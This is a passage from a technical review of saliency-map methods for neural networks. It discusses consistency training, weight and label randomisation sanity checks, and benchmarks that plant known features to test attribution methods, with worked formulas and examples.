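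*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, from July 2026, trains image classifiers so that their attributions move with the picture. It divides an image into 16 regions. A search called LIMA starts from a blank picture and repeatedly adds the region that most improves a score. The score is high when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a high probability, the model is confident, and the remaining regions give the class a low one. The search stops once the selected regions alone give the class a probability of 0.7.

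The method then transforms the image, for example by flipping it, and trains the network to select the corresponding regions in the same order. Let $r_i^*$ be the region that should come next at step $i$, and let $q_i(r)$ be the search's score if it adds region $r$ instead. With $N$ comparisons in total and a required margin $\delta$, the ranking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_{r \ne r_i^*} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(q_i(r) - q_i(r_i^*) + \delta\big)$$

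where $r$ ranges over the regions not yet selected. If the margin is 0.2 and the right region scores 0.6, a rival that scores 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.1. A second term penalises the network if the final selection $S$ in the transformed image gives the class a probability $p(S)$ that is too low:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stop}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.7 - p(S) + \delta), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, g\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{stop}})$$

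$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $\lambda$ weights the new terms. The switch $g$ is 1 only if the network classifies the original image correctly and confidently and the selected area is small. Otherwise it is 0, so that training does not reinforce poor evidence.

The main test of attributions used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. GC and CGC are earlier methods that train for consistent gradient-based maps. Insertion measures how quickly the class probability rises as the highest-ranked regions are added, and deletion measures how much remains as they are removed, so lower is better:

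| Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| New method | 93.3% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |
| GC | 91.9% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| CGC | 92.6% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |

The paper scores faithfulness separately from stability, and both improve. Both also improved in a larger transformer. However, LIMA supplies the training targets and computes all three attribution scores in the table, which favours the new method over GC and CGC.

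The insertion score can also rise without the search becoming more accurate, because it tracks the class probability that the selected regions give on their own, and the training loss directly raises this probability. Suppose a dog's head alone gives "dog" a probability of 0.4 before training and 0.8 afterwards. Insertion then improves even if the search picks the head first both times. The gain may come mostly from the network learning to recognise objects from fragments.

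Smaller selections alone could also account for much of the rise in the stability score from 0.14 to 0.27. The score is the overlap between the regions selected before and after a flip, divided by their combined area. When that combined area exceeds two thirds of the image, the paper multiplies the score by the fraction of the image outside it. The original network selected 55% of the image on average, and two unrelated selections of that size would cover about 80% together and score about 0.08. The paper gives the average after training as 24%, 31% or 37% in different places, and unrelated selections of those sizes would score between 0.14 and 0.23.

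Grad-ECLIP, a separate gradient-based method, gave mixed results. After training, the share of its maps that hit the labelled object fell from 86.6% to 86.4% for ViT-B/16 but rose from 49.1% to 55.9% for the larger model. These figures measure agreement with human labels rather than faithfulness.

Accuracy on transformed images can be measured without an attribution method. Averaged over cropping, rotation, warping and scaling, it rose by 0.55 percentage points for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and by 0.33 for another, ConvNeXt-B. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.12 and 0.30 points respectively. The small gains on transformed images fit the idea that the networks use more consistent evidence. The blanking test suggested earlier for the T-shirt could check this directly, as long as LIMA is not used to choose the regions.

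### Training for stable rankings

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, trained networks to keep the same top features when an attacker alters the input. If we number the features from the highest gradient score $e_1$ to the lowest $e_d$, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i \le k}\ \sum_{j > k} (e_i - e_j) + \lambda_2 \|H\|$$

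The middle term widens the gap between the scores of the top $k$ features and the rest, so an attacker has to change the scores more to reorder them. The last term keeps $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, small so that the gradient changes slowly.

On handwritten digits, 85.7% of the top 50 pixels stayed in the top 50 under attack after training with the full method, compared with 59.0% after ordinary training. Penalising $H$ alone gave 85.2%, so the gap term added little. The gap term helped more on a dataset of brain networks, where the share was 45.5% with ordinary training, 58.2% with the penalty on $H$ alone and 71.6% with the full method. On a table of bank customers, the full method did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 80.4% compared with 83.0%.

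Chen and colleagues also scored faithfulness separately, using three measures. They conclude that the new explanations are faithful, which is a weaker claim than saying that training made them more faithful.

The gap term can also change what the model relies on. With duplicated features, $2x_1$ and $3x_1 - x_2$ make the same predictions on the data, but the gap between scores is 2 for the first model and 4 for the second. The gap term therefore favours $3x_1 - x_2$, even though it relies on $x_2$, which $2x_1$ does not use.

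### Stability from ordinary training

A special loss may not be necessary. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour found in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (May 2026) that raising the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, can make gradient attributions much more robust.

Gradient descent with a large learning rate can settle only in wide minima, as a loss with a single weight $w$ shows. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$, its slope is $aw$, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $(1 - \eta a)w$. The weight settles at the minimum only if the curvature $a$ is below $2/\eta$. Above that, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away. A rate of 0.1 allows curvatures below 20, while a rate of 0.5 allows only those below 4.

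This matters for explanations because the first layer multiplies inputs by weights, so a small change to an input has the same effect as some change to those weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues use earlier results on this connection to prove that a higher learning rate tends to lower the function's curvature with respect to the inputs as well. The proof concerns averages near the end of training and assumes, among other things, that a certain signal-to-noise ratio in the layers does not fall as the learning rate rises.

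They tested this on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Sensitivity is the largest change that an attack could produce in a map scaled to length 1, with a small penalty for changing the model's output. Its maximum is about 2. For ResNet-50, training with a high learning rate reduced sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. Penalising the gradient directly gave a sensitivity of 0.11 and 84% accuracy, but training took about four times as long.

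Replacing the ReLUs with smoother functions after training reduced the explanations' sensitivity to 0.00, but only because the model no longer worked. Its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

The main comparison covers accuracy, sensitivity and compute, but not faithfulness. There is still reason to expect lower curvature to make gradients more faithful to the new model. If the curvature is at most $\lambda$ along a change of length $d$, the gradient predicts the effect of that change with an error of at most $\lambda d^2/2$. For a change of length 0.1, reducing $\lambda$ from 10 to 2 lowers the largest possible error from 0.05 to 0.01. Measuring infidelity before and after training would show whether the actual error also falls.

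The benefit often does not extend to attention-based explanations. In a transformer, each part of the input, such as a patch of an image, draws on the other parts according to attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Some methods use these weights as the explanation. An attacker can hardly change the weights if they must stay nearly equal, but if they can concentrate on one patch, an attack may move them from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0). Higher learning rates allow more concentration, so they can make these explanations less robust.

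Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the benefit by no longer requiring the attention weights to add up to 1, though the result depended heavily on which function they used instead. The transformer must also be trained from scratch, because existing parameters don't work with the new function.

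## What do randomised weights and labels reveal about saliency maps?

Researchers average explanations and retrain networks to keep the explanations from changing. Adebayo and colleagues instead altered networks so much that a faithful explanation ought to change, and then looked for methods whose maps stayed the same.

### Replacing the weights

One of their two tests replaces trained weights with random ones. In the cascading version, the researchers randomise the layer that produces the class scores and recompute the saliency map. They then do the same for each layer below in turn, keeping the earlier layers randomised, until no trained weights remain. In the single-layer version, they randomise one layer and keep the others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

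They ran the test in 17 steps on Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one with only fully connected layers, which classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and garments (FashionMNIST). The small networks classified 99.2% and 98.7% of new digits correctly.

The researchers used four measures to compare each new map with the original. Two were rank correlations between the pixels' scores, one using signed scores and one using absolute values. The others were structural similarity and the correlation between histograms of the directions in which each map's brightness changes. As a baseline, the researchers compared gradient maps with random noise and got almost exactly 0 on every measure.

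Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed in any of the networks, even when every weight was random. The researchers also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from a skeletal X-ray, and its maps were virtually indistinguishable whether the weights were trained or random.

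Grad-CAM's pass is not clear-cut, because its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals after randomisation, measured by structural similarity, as those of the two methods that failed. A coarse, smooth map can score high on this measure even after its highlights have moved, as is also the case with small changes to the input.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues kept the architecture but shuffled the labels of the MNIST and FashionMNIST training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8. They then trained the small networks to more than 95% accuracy on these shuffled labels. A network can reach that accuracy only by memorising the training images, and on new images the networks did no better than guessing. The researchers compared the saliency maps of each network with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

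Gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's highlights became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation's maps also changed visibly, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. A viewer could easily have mistaken them for explanations of a working classifier.

This result is harder to interpret than the one for random weights. A network that memorises digits still has to use the strokes, since the black background is the same in most of the images. A faithful map of such a network could therefore highlight the digit too, but it should score the individual strokes differently.

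### Integrated Gradients with and without signs

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores. In the absolute-value maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of Inception v3, and the rank correlation stayed high. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, and both methods gave the same curve as plain gradients.

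Multiplying by the input causes this. Suppose we multiply an image with 80 black pixels (value 0) and 20 white pixels (value 1) by two unrelated random gradients. Both maps are zero at the 80 black pixels. If we take absolute values, those pixels share the lowest rank in both maps, and the rank correlation averages about 0.98 even though the gradients are unrelated. If we keep the signs and each map has ten positive and ten negative scores, the zeros fall in the middle of the ranking and the correlation averages 0.

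Binder and colleagues mention a note by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, which showed that the method passes the cascading test if the scores keep their signs. The note answered a paper by Adebayo and three colleagues that preceded their work on sanity checks. Its criticism of absolute values is sound for the scores themselves, because a negative score means that a pixel counts against the class, and taking absolute values discards this information. In the later paper on sanity checks, Adebayo and colleagues report results both with and without signs, and their warning is about what people see. A user who looks only at the absolute-value picture could mistake the outline of the bird for something the network has learned.

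### Why an untrained network draws edges

Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which barely responded to randomisation, also produced the saliency maps most like the output of an edge detector. When they erased everything except the edges from some images, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as before.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* traces part of the resemblance between saliency maps and edge maps to the convolutional architecture, using a network with a single small filter whose outputs pass through ReLUs and are then added up. A one-dimensional example has a row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and an arbitrary filter that computes 3 times a pixel minus 2 times its right-hand neighbour. The filter's five results are 1, 1, −7, 5 and 5, so the ReLU switches off only the unit that straddles the edge.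 A pixel's slope, which is how fast the network's output changes with that pixel, is the sum of two terms: 3 if the pixel's own unit is on, and −2 if the unit to its left is on. The slopes for the four middle pixels are therefore 1, −2, 3 and 1. They differ from 1 only at the two pixels beside the edge, even though the filter was not trained to find edges.

These slopes are also correct, since raising the third pixel slightly lowers the output twice as fast as raising the second increases it. A map that looks like a drawing of edges can therefore be faithful, and we can't tell whether it is just by looking at it.

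Randomising a model's weights can help show whether a saliency map depends on the model or only on the image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a method that finds a mask of pixels sufficient to preserve a model's output. Its masks can look like an edge detector's output, but an edge detector doesn't use the model's weights, so randomising them would leave its correlation and overlap at 1. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the correlation between the method's masks before and after full randomisation was only 0.28, and the overlap between the selected regions was 0.04.

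Guided Backpropagation shows no such dependence on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that under certain conditions the method partly reconstructs the input image and is unaffected by random weights.

### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result may be due to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network responds to whatever is in the image, its map will highlight the digit, as a correct map for the trained network would. The similarity between the two maps would then not be evidence for or against the method.

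They express this as a problem of confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps, so the effect of the weights has to be examined task by task. Let $S(x; M)$ be the map for image $x$ and network $M$, let $M_t$ be a network trained on task $t$, and let $M'$ be a random network. Their measure of the effect is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

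where the last factor is the probability that image $x$ came from task $t$.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on something other than the whole picture. In one, they deleted half of the digit in half of the images and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. They also paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the photograph from a particular group of classes. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy.

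Guided Backpropagation passed the randomisation test in these tasks. For the espresso and baboon, the random network's map had positive scores on both photographs, while the trained network's map had positive scores only on the espresso. Plain gradients gave the same result. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer gradients to Guided Backpropagation.

They present example maps and don't measure similarity over many images, but the examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is always independent of the weights. The method still fails on ordinary photographs. For a picture of a single bird, an untrained network would give much the same map as an ordinary trained classifier.

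The measure $\Lambda$ is also very easy to satisfy, because a method can show an effect due to one artificial task even if it fails on every natural one. Suppose the ordinary digit task and the deletion task are equally likely. An intact digit is then twice as likely to come from the ordinary task as from the deletion task, which damages half of its images. If a pixel's score differs by 0 on the ordinary task and by 0.6 on the deletion task, $\Lambda$ at that pixel is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.6 = 0.2$. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that their version of the test may be too weak to tell methods apart.

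The result can also vary with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to networks that locate objects in a picture, and singles out EfficientDet-D0 as giving explanations that pass.

### Images and text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, compared Integrated Gradients with a version that does not multiply by the difference between input and baseline. After they randomised the top three layers of Inception, the map without the multiplier looked random, while the usual map still showed the picture. The usual map's structural similarity to the original map was about twice as high.

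For text, they used BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Here both versions passed. After randomisation, the median cosine similarity with the original scores was close to zero.

The difference comes from how the methods score a word. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers, and Integrated Gradients gives each number a score. Kokhlikyan and colleagues added these scores up to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, and the numbers have no visible pattern comparable to the outline of a bird. So the failure on images came mostly from combining the multiplier with absolute values or structural similarity. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing image maps both with and without the multiplier to see how much of the pattern comes from the input.

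### Why noise gets the best score

A map of random noise does very well in these tests, as mentioned earlier, and Binder and colleagues derive this from the formula for structural similarity. For a patch of two maps $A$ and $B$ with means $m_A$ and $m_B$, variances $v_A$ and $v_B$, and covariance $c$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{k_1 + 2m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2c}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

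where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small positive constants. If we hold the means and variances fixed, only $c$ can change. Among maps whose covariance is not negative, the second fraction is smallest when $c = 0$. The first fraction is never larger than 1 in size, because $2|m_A m_B| \le m_A^2 + m_B^2$. So two uncorrelated maps have a similarity of at most

$$\frac{k_2}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

which is close to zero. In this test a low similarity is a good result, and independent noise achieves it without containing any information about the model.

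Adding noise to a good map also improves its score. Suppose a method's maps before and after randomisation have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.8, and let $k_2 = 0.01$. Their similarity is $1.61/2.01 = 0.80$. Adding independent noise with variance 4 to each map leaves the covariance at 0.8 but raises each variance to 5, so the similarity falls to $1.61/10.01 = 0.16$. The method now looks far more sensitive to the weights, although the noise has only made its maps worse.

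Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the average squared difference between normalised maps. The average squared difference between two uncorrelated maps with mean 0 is 2, and gradients and Integrated Gradients came close to this value in their experiments. The gradients of deep ReLU networks fluctuate in a way that resembles noise, which may explain part of their success in the test. Running the method twice would not reveal this fluctuation, because the gradient at a given input is the same every time.

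### What random upper layers leave in place

The cascade randomises the network from the top down, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for much of the test. A faithful map should keep giving low scores to the features that those layers ignore. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16, an image network, and randomised the rest five times. In LRP's maps, a lake's surface and a golf course's grass kept low scores, while the golf ball and the outline of a fish still stood out.

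They give two further reasons for such persistence. One is that strong activations usually remain influential under random weights. Suppose a unit receives a set $X_L$ of strong activations and a set $X_S$ of weak ones, with each strong activation at least $K$ times as large as any weak one. We draw the weights at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. When the strong activations contribute positively, the probability that the weak ones together contribute at least as much is at most

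$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|X_L|}{|X_S|}}\right)$$

With $K = 10$ and sets of equal size, this is about 3%. With nine weak activations for every strong one, it is only about 9%. The proof covers a single unit, but it agrees with what the researchers saw in whole networks.

The other reason applies to networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. If we randomise the layer, the copied part stays the same. For example, let $f = 10x_1 + wx_2$, where the first term comes through the skip connection, and let randomisation change $w$ from 1 to −1. The gradient changes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a faithful explanation should change only slightly. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated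 with the original ones, and LRP's map barely changed.

So similar maps halfway through the cascade are weak evidence against a method. But this objection does not explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps also stayed the same at the end of the cascade, when no trained layers were left.

### Methods that fail and still find important pixels

Binder and colleagues began their investigation because two kinds of test disagreed. In occlusion tests, which cover the highest-scoring regions and measure how far the output falls, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Binder and colleagues ran these tests on three networks with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, covering each region with a blurred copy of itself.

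Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, report a similar order. They replaced the top 20% of pixels step by step and added up the fall in the class score, so a higher total is better. For VGG16, the best total was 2.30 for Guided Backpropagation, 1.85 for Integrated Gradients and 1.59 for a random ranking. For ResNet18, the totals were 1.76, 1.23 and 1.07. The comparison somewhat favours Guided Backpropagation, because Zimmermann and Loho used validation images to choose which layers to explain for that method but not for Integrated Gradients.

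The tests can disagree without either being wrong. Srinivas and Fleuret found that maps from one network can identify the pixels that another network does not need. Most competent classifiers rely on the object in a photograph, so a method that traced the object would do well in an occlusion test without using the classifier's weights. It would be useful for finding the object, but it could not show that a particular network relied on the background instead.

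### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test, adopting two changes that Binder and colleagues had suggested. They recommend dividing each map by the square root of its average squared score rather than by its most extreme score, which can depend on a single pixel. They also randomise from the input upwards, so that random upper layers never receive signals from trained lower ones.

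Their Smooth test deals with noise by averaging. It adds slight noise to the input $N$ times, computes the maps $e_i$ from the original network and $\hat e_i$ from the randomised one, and compares the averages with a similarity measure $\rho$:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat e_i\Big)$$

In the example above, averaging 50 copies would reduce the noise variance from 4 to 0.08 and bring the similarity back up from 0.16 to 0.74.

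Hedström and colleagues applied this to seven methods with $N = 50$. The similarity scores of gradient-based methods rose strongly, meaning they did worse, while those of Guided Backpropagation and one version of LRP hardly changed. The largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had improved the gradient-based methods' earlier scores, but the noise that averaging removes seems to explain only about a tenth of the gap. The Smooth test also can't detect a map that is only fresh noise, because the averages of unrelated maps are still unrelated.

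The Efficient test avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in a map into $B$ bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. If $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$, then

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i, \qquad q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $\hat e$ is now the map from a fully randomised network. The idea is that a random network's output is less informative, so its explanation should be more disordered. With four bins, a map with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.94. If randomisation spreads the scores evenly, the entropy rises to 1.39, and the result is 0.47.

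This repair catches noise, since a noise map is as disordered before randomisation as after it and so scores about 0, as does an edge detector. But the entropy ignores where in the image the attribution scores are. A map whose highlight moves from a dog's head to an empty corner also scores 0 if the histogram stays the same, even though it now highlights a completely different part of the image. Shuffling the pixels of any map before and after randomisation would not change its result either.

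Hedström and colleagues used the Efficient test to compare ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently the best, and none reached the disorder that complete randomness would produce. The ranking that had seemed to separate good methods from bad ones did not hold across tasks.

### One network, several verdicts

The choice of measure can still reverse the result. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, describes a small transformer for medical images that divides each picture into 196 patches and produces its own map of the evidence. Angelakis fully randomised the network and compared the maps for 28 images:

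| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The two rollout methods trace attention weights through the layers, and RISE averages the results of many random masks. The network's own map hardly changed when measured by cosine similarity, but its most important patches were almost entirely different. For comparison, two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top patches by chance.

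Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and nearly equal. For example, (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.92, although every patch that is high in one is low in the other. Angelakis warns against relying on cosine similarity for this reason, but also calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method on every measure. That claim is inconsistent with the table, where Integrated Gradients has the lowest cosine similarity of the six methods but the second-highest overlap.

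Other papers from 2026 use different measures. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and defines the change in a map as one minus the absolute correlation, so a map whose values all switch sign counts as unchanged.

A map can also become constant when the weights are randomised. *Playing the network backward* (2026) counts this as a similarity of 0, the best possible result. It happened with LIME and SHAP on a ResNet-50 whose output no longer depended on any part of the picture, so a constant map was the correct explanation. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) reports the same situation in one of its driving networks and treats the rank correlation as undefined.

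There is also no agreed threshold for passing the test. For a network that steers a car, *Mechanism Parity* reports that the rank correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.44 partway through the cascade and was 0.56 at the end. The paper concludes that the map depends substantially on the trained weights. Someone who expected the correlation to approach zero, as it did for every method in Angelakis's table, could consider 0.56 a partial failure.

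*GNN-VIEW* (2026) offers a better standard of comparison. It explains a weather model with Integrated Gradients, randomises the weights with five seeds, and compares the random models' maps with one another as well as with the trained model's map. The similarity among the random models' maps shows how much similarity the architecture and input produce alone. The trained model's map always resembled the random models' maps less than they resembled each other, so training had changed the map more than a new set of random weights did. By this standard, the steering network's 0.56 would be reassuring if random networks agreed with one another at 0.8, but worrying if they agreed at 0.3.

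### What a pass or a failure licenses

A failure is the strongest evidence against a method when every layer is random, the scores keep their signs, and the maps are at least as similar to each other as those of two random networks. It then justifies rejecting the method for debugging that network on that kind of image. In the X-ray example, an untrained network gives the same map, so a doctor can't tell from the map whether the trained network has learned anything about bones. The trained network may still rely on the highlighted pixels, since the test does not check this.

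If only the upper layers are randomised, similar maps before and after are grounds to reject a saliency method only if we can show that the network's reliance on its input features has changed. One way to show this is to alter the same few regions of the input before and after randomisation and compare the effects on the output.

Passing the randomisation test shows that a saliency map depends on the model's weights, which rules out an edge detector. Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity score can show whether randomisation affects the explanation, but can't be used to rank the methods that pass. A method with a similarity of 0.1 isn't necessarily better than one with 0.3, because the lower score may come from noise, or from changes in the map that are larger than the changes in the network.

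Passing a randomisation test also does not show that the map highlights the right pixels. A gradient map that highlights the wrong pixels responds to new weights as strongly as a correct one. Such an error would have been visible in Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs, because the label depended on the espresso and a map centred on the baboon would have been wrong.

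## Can an explanation be tested against a known answer?

For the paired photographs of an espresso and a baboon, we know roughly which areas a correct map should highlight. Several benchmarks extend this idea by scoring explanations against ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which features a model relies on. Researchers get this knowledge by planting features in the training data, setting a network's weights themselves, or making realistic edits to an input and measuring how the model responds.

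### Planting features in the data

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They used 10 kinds of object and 10 kinds of scene, with 1,000 images of each combination. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

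They then checked what each network had learned. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, no better than guessing, and raised the scene network's from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite effect. A pasted dog should therefore get higher scores in the object network than in the scene network, and we can test this without knowing any pixel's exact importance.

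The model contrast score is the difference between the object's average attribution in the two networks. It was highest for TCAV, which measures how the output responds when internal activations move towards a human concept such as "dog". Grad-CAM was close behind. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed when the researchers varied how much a network relied on the dog, which agrees with the randomisation tests. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best on another measure, which tests whether the scene network's map gives a pasted object lower scores than the scenery it covers.

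Yang and Kim also adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the network's outputs. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients still gave the dog much higher scores than the scenery in over 80% of images. This result is weaker evidence than the others because the maps included only positive scores. If the dog's head raised the output by 3 and its body lowered it by 3, the output would stay the same, but a correct map of positive scores would highlight the head.

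Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, planted features that a network must use to be accurate. They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs predicted the new labels. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image with a positive label and no others. A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of 50%, and its chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images is below 1 in $10^{40}$.

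The same method works if the labels are only partly random. If each label keeps its original value with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, a network that doesn't use the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.8$, for example, any network that reliably exceeds 80% must be using the artefact.

The watermark's position varies within a rectangle, and a network can recognise a negative image by the absence of a watermark there. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the relevant region $F$ as everywhere the artefact could appear, in both kinds of image. If $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, their measure is the share of the attribution that falls inside the region:

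$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

A map of random scores would put about 40% of its attribution in a region that covers 40% of the image. Zhou and colleagues expect a correct map to put close to 100% of its attribution in the region, whatever the region's size.

Researchers trained 100 networks, each with one of five artefacts: a watermark, blurring, dimming, a colour shift or pixel noise. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, a gradient-based version of SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead a user about why a network gave a negative answer.

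The target of 100% may be slightly too strict. Suppose a network computes $2w + b$, where $w$ is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and $b$ varies between −1 and 1 with the bird's colour. The output always has the same sign as $w$, so the network is perfectly accurate, but a faithful gradient would give $b$ a third of the credit. Training discourages this because $b$ is unrelated to the label. Still, high accuracy proves that the network uses the watermark but doesn't rule out that it also uses other features.

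Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A network with attention weights classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could only do by using the articles. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

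Rationale models, which select some of a review's words and classify the review from those alone, found the articles almost perfectly. They did worse when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, because they often selected articles from the other half too.

### The designed rule and the learned rule

The random labels matter because without them a network can solve a task in a way its designer did not intend. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues built a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background always matched the animal, and argued that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on these pictures and found that it was also highly accurate when it saw only the animals, so a map that highlighted the animals could have been correct.

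*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example. Its training set contained just two images, one per class. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another near the lower right edge. A network learned to classify both images correctly. It still classified both correctly when shown only the edge objects, but got only one right when shown only the central objects. The researchers concluded that it had learned to ignore the central objects, although the design treated these as relevant too.

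A network can fit two training images without using everything in them, so the example does not show how often networks ignore features in realistic datasets. An accuracy of 50% also does not quite prove that the central objects have no effect, since they could change the network's scores without changing its answers. But equally accurate models can still have different correct attributions, as $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ do in the example with duplicated features.

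Random labels remove most of this ambiguity, because no feature outside the planted region can replace the artefact. The network may still use only one letter of the watermark. Under Zhou and colleagues' measure, a map that highlights just that letter gets a full score, but so does a map that highlights only a letter the network ignores.

### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the network's weights themselves instead of training it, so they know what it computes. Their main network receives an image with patches in four colours on a dark grey background, counts the pixels of each patch colour and outputs the most common one.

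To recognise a colour, the network needs units that respond to exactly one brightness value. For whole numbers $x$, the function

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. For $i = 4$, the inputs 4, 5 and 6 give 0, 1 and 1. The function $I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x))$ is then 1 only when $x = N$. A detector for a colour with red, green and blue values $R$, $G$ and $B$ combines three of these functions:

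$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

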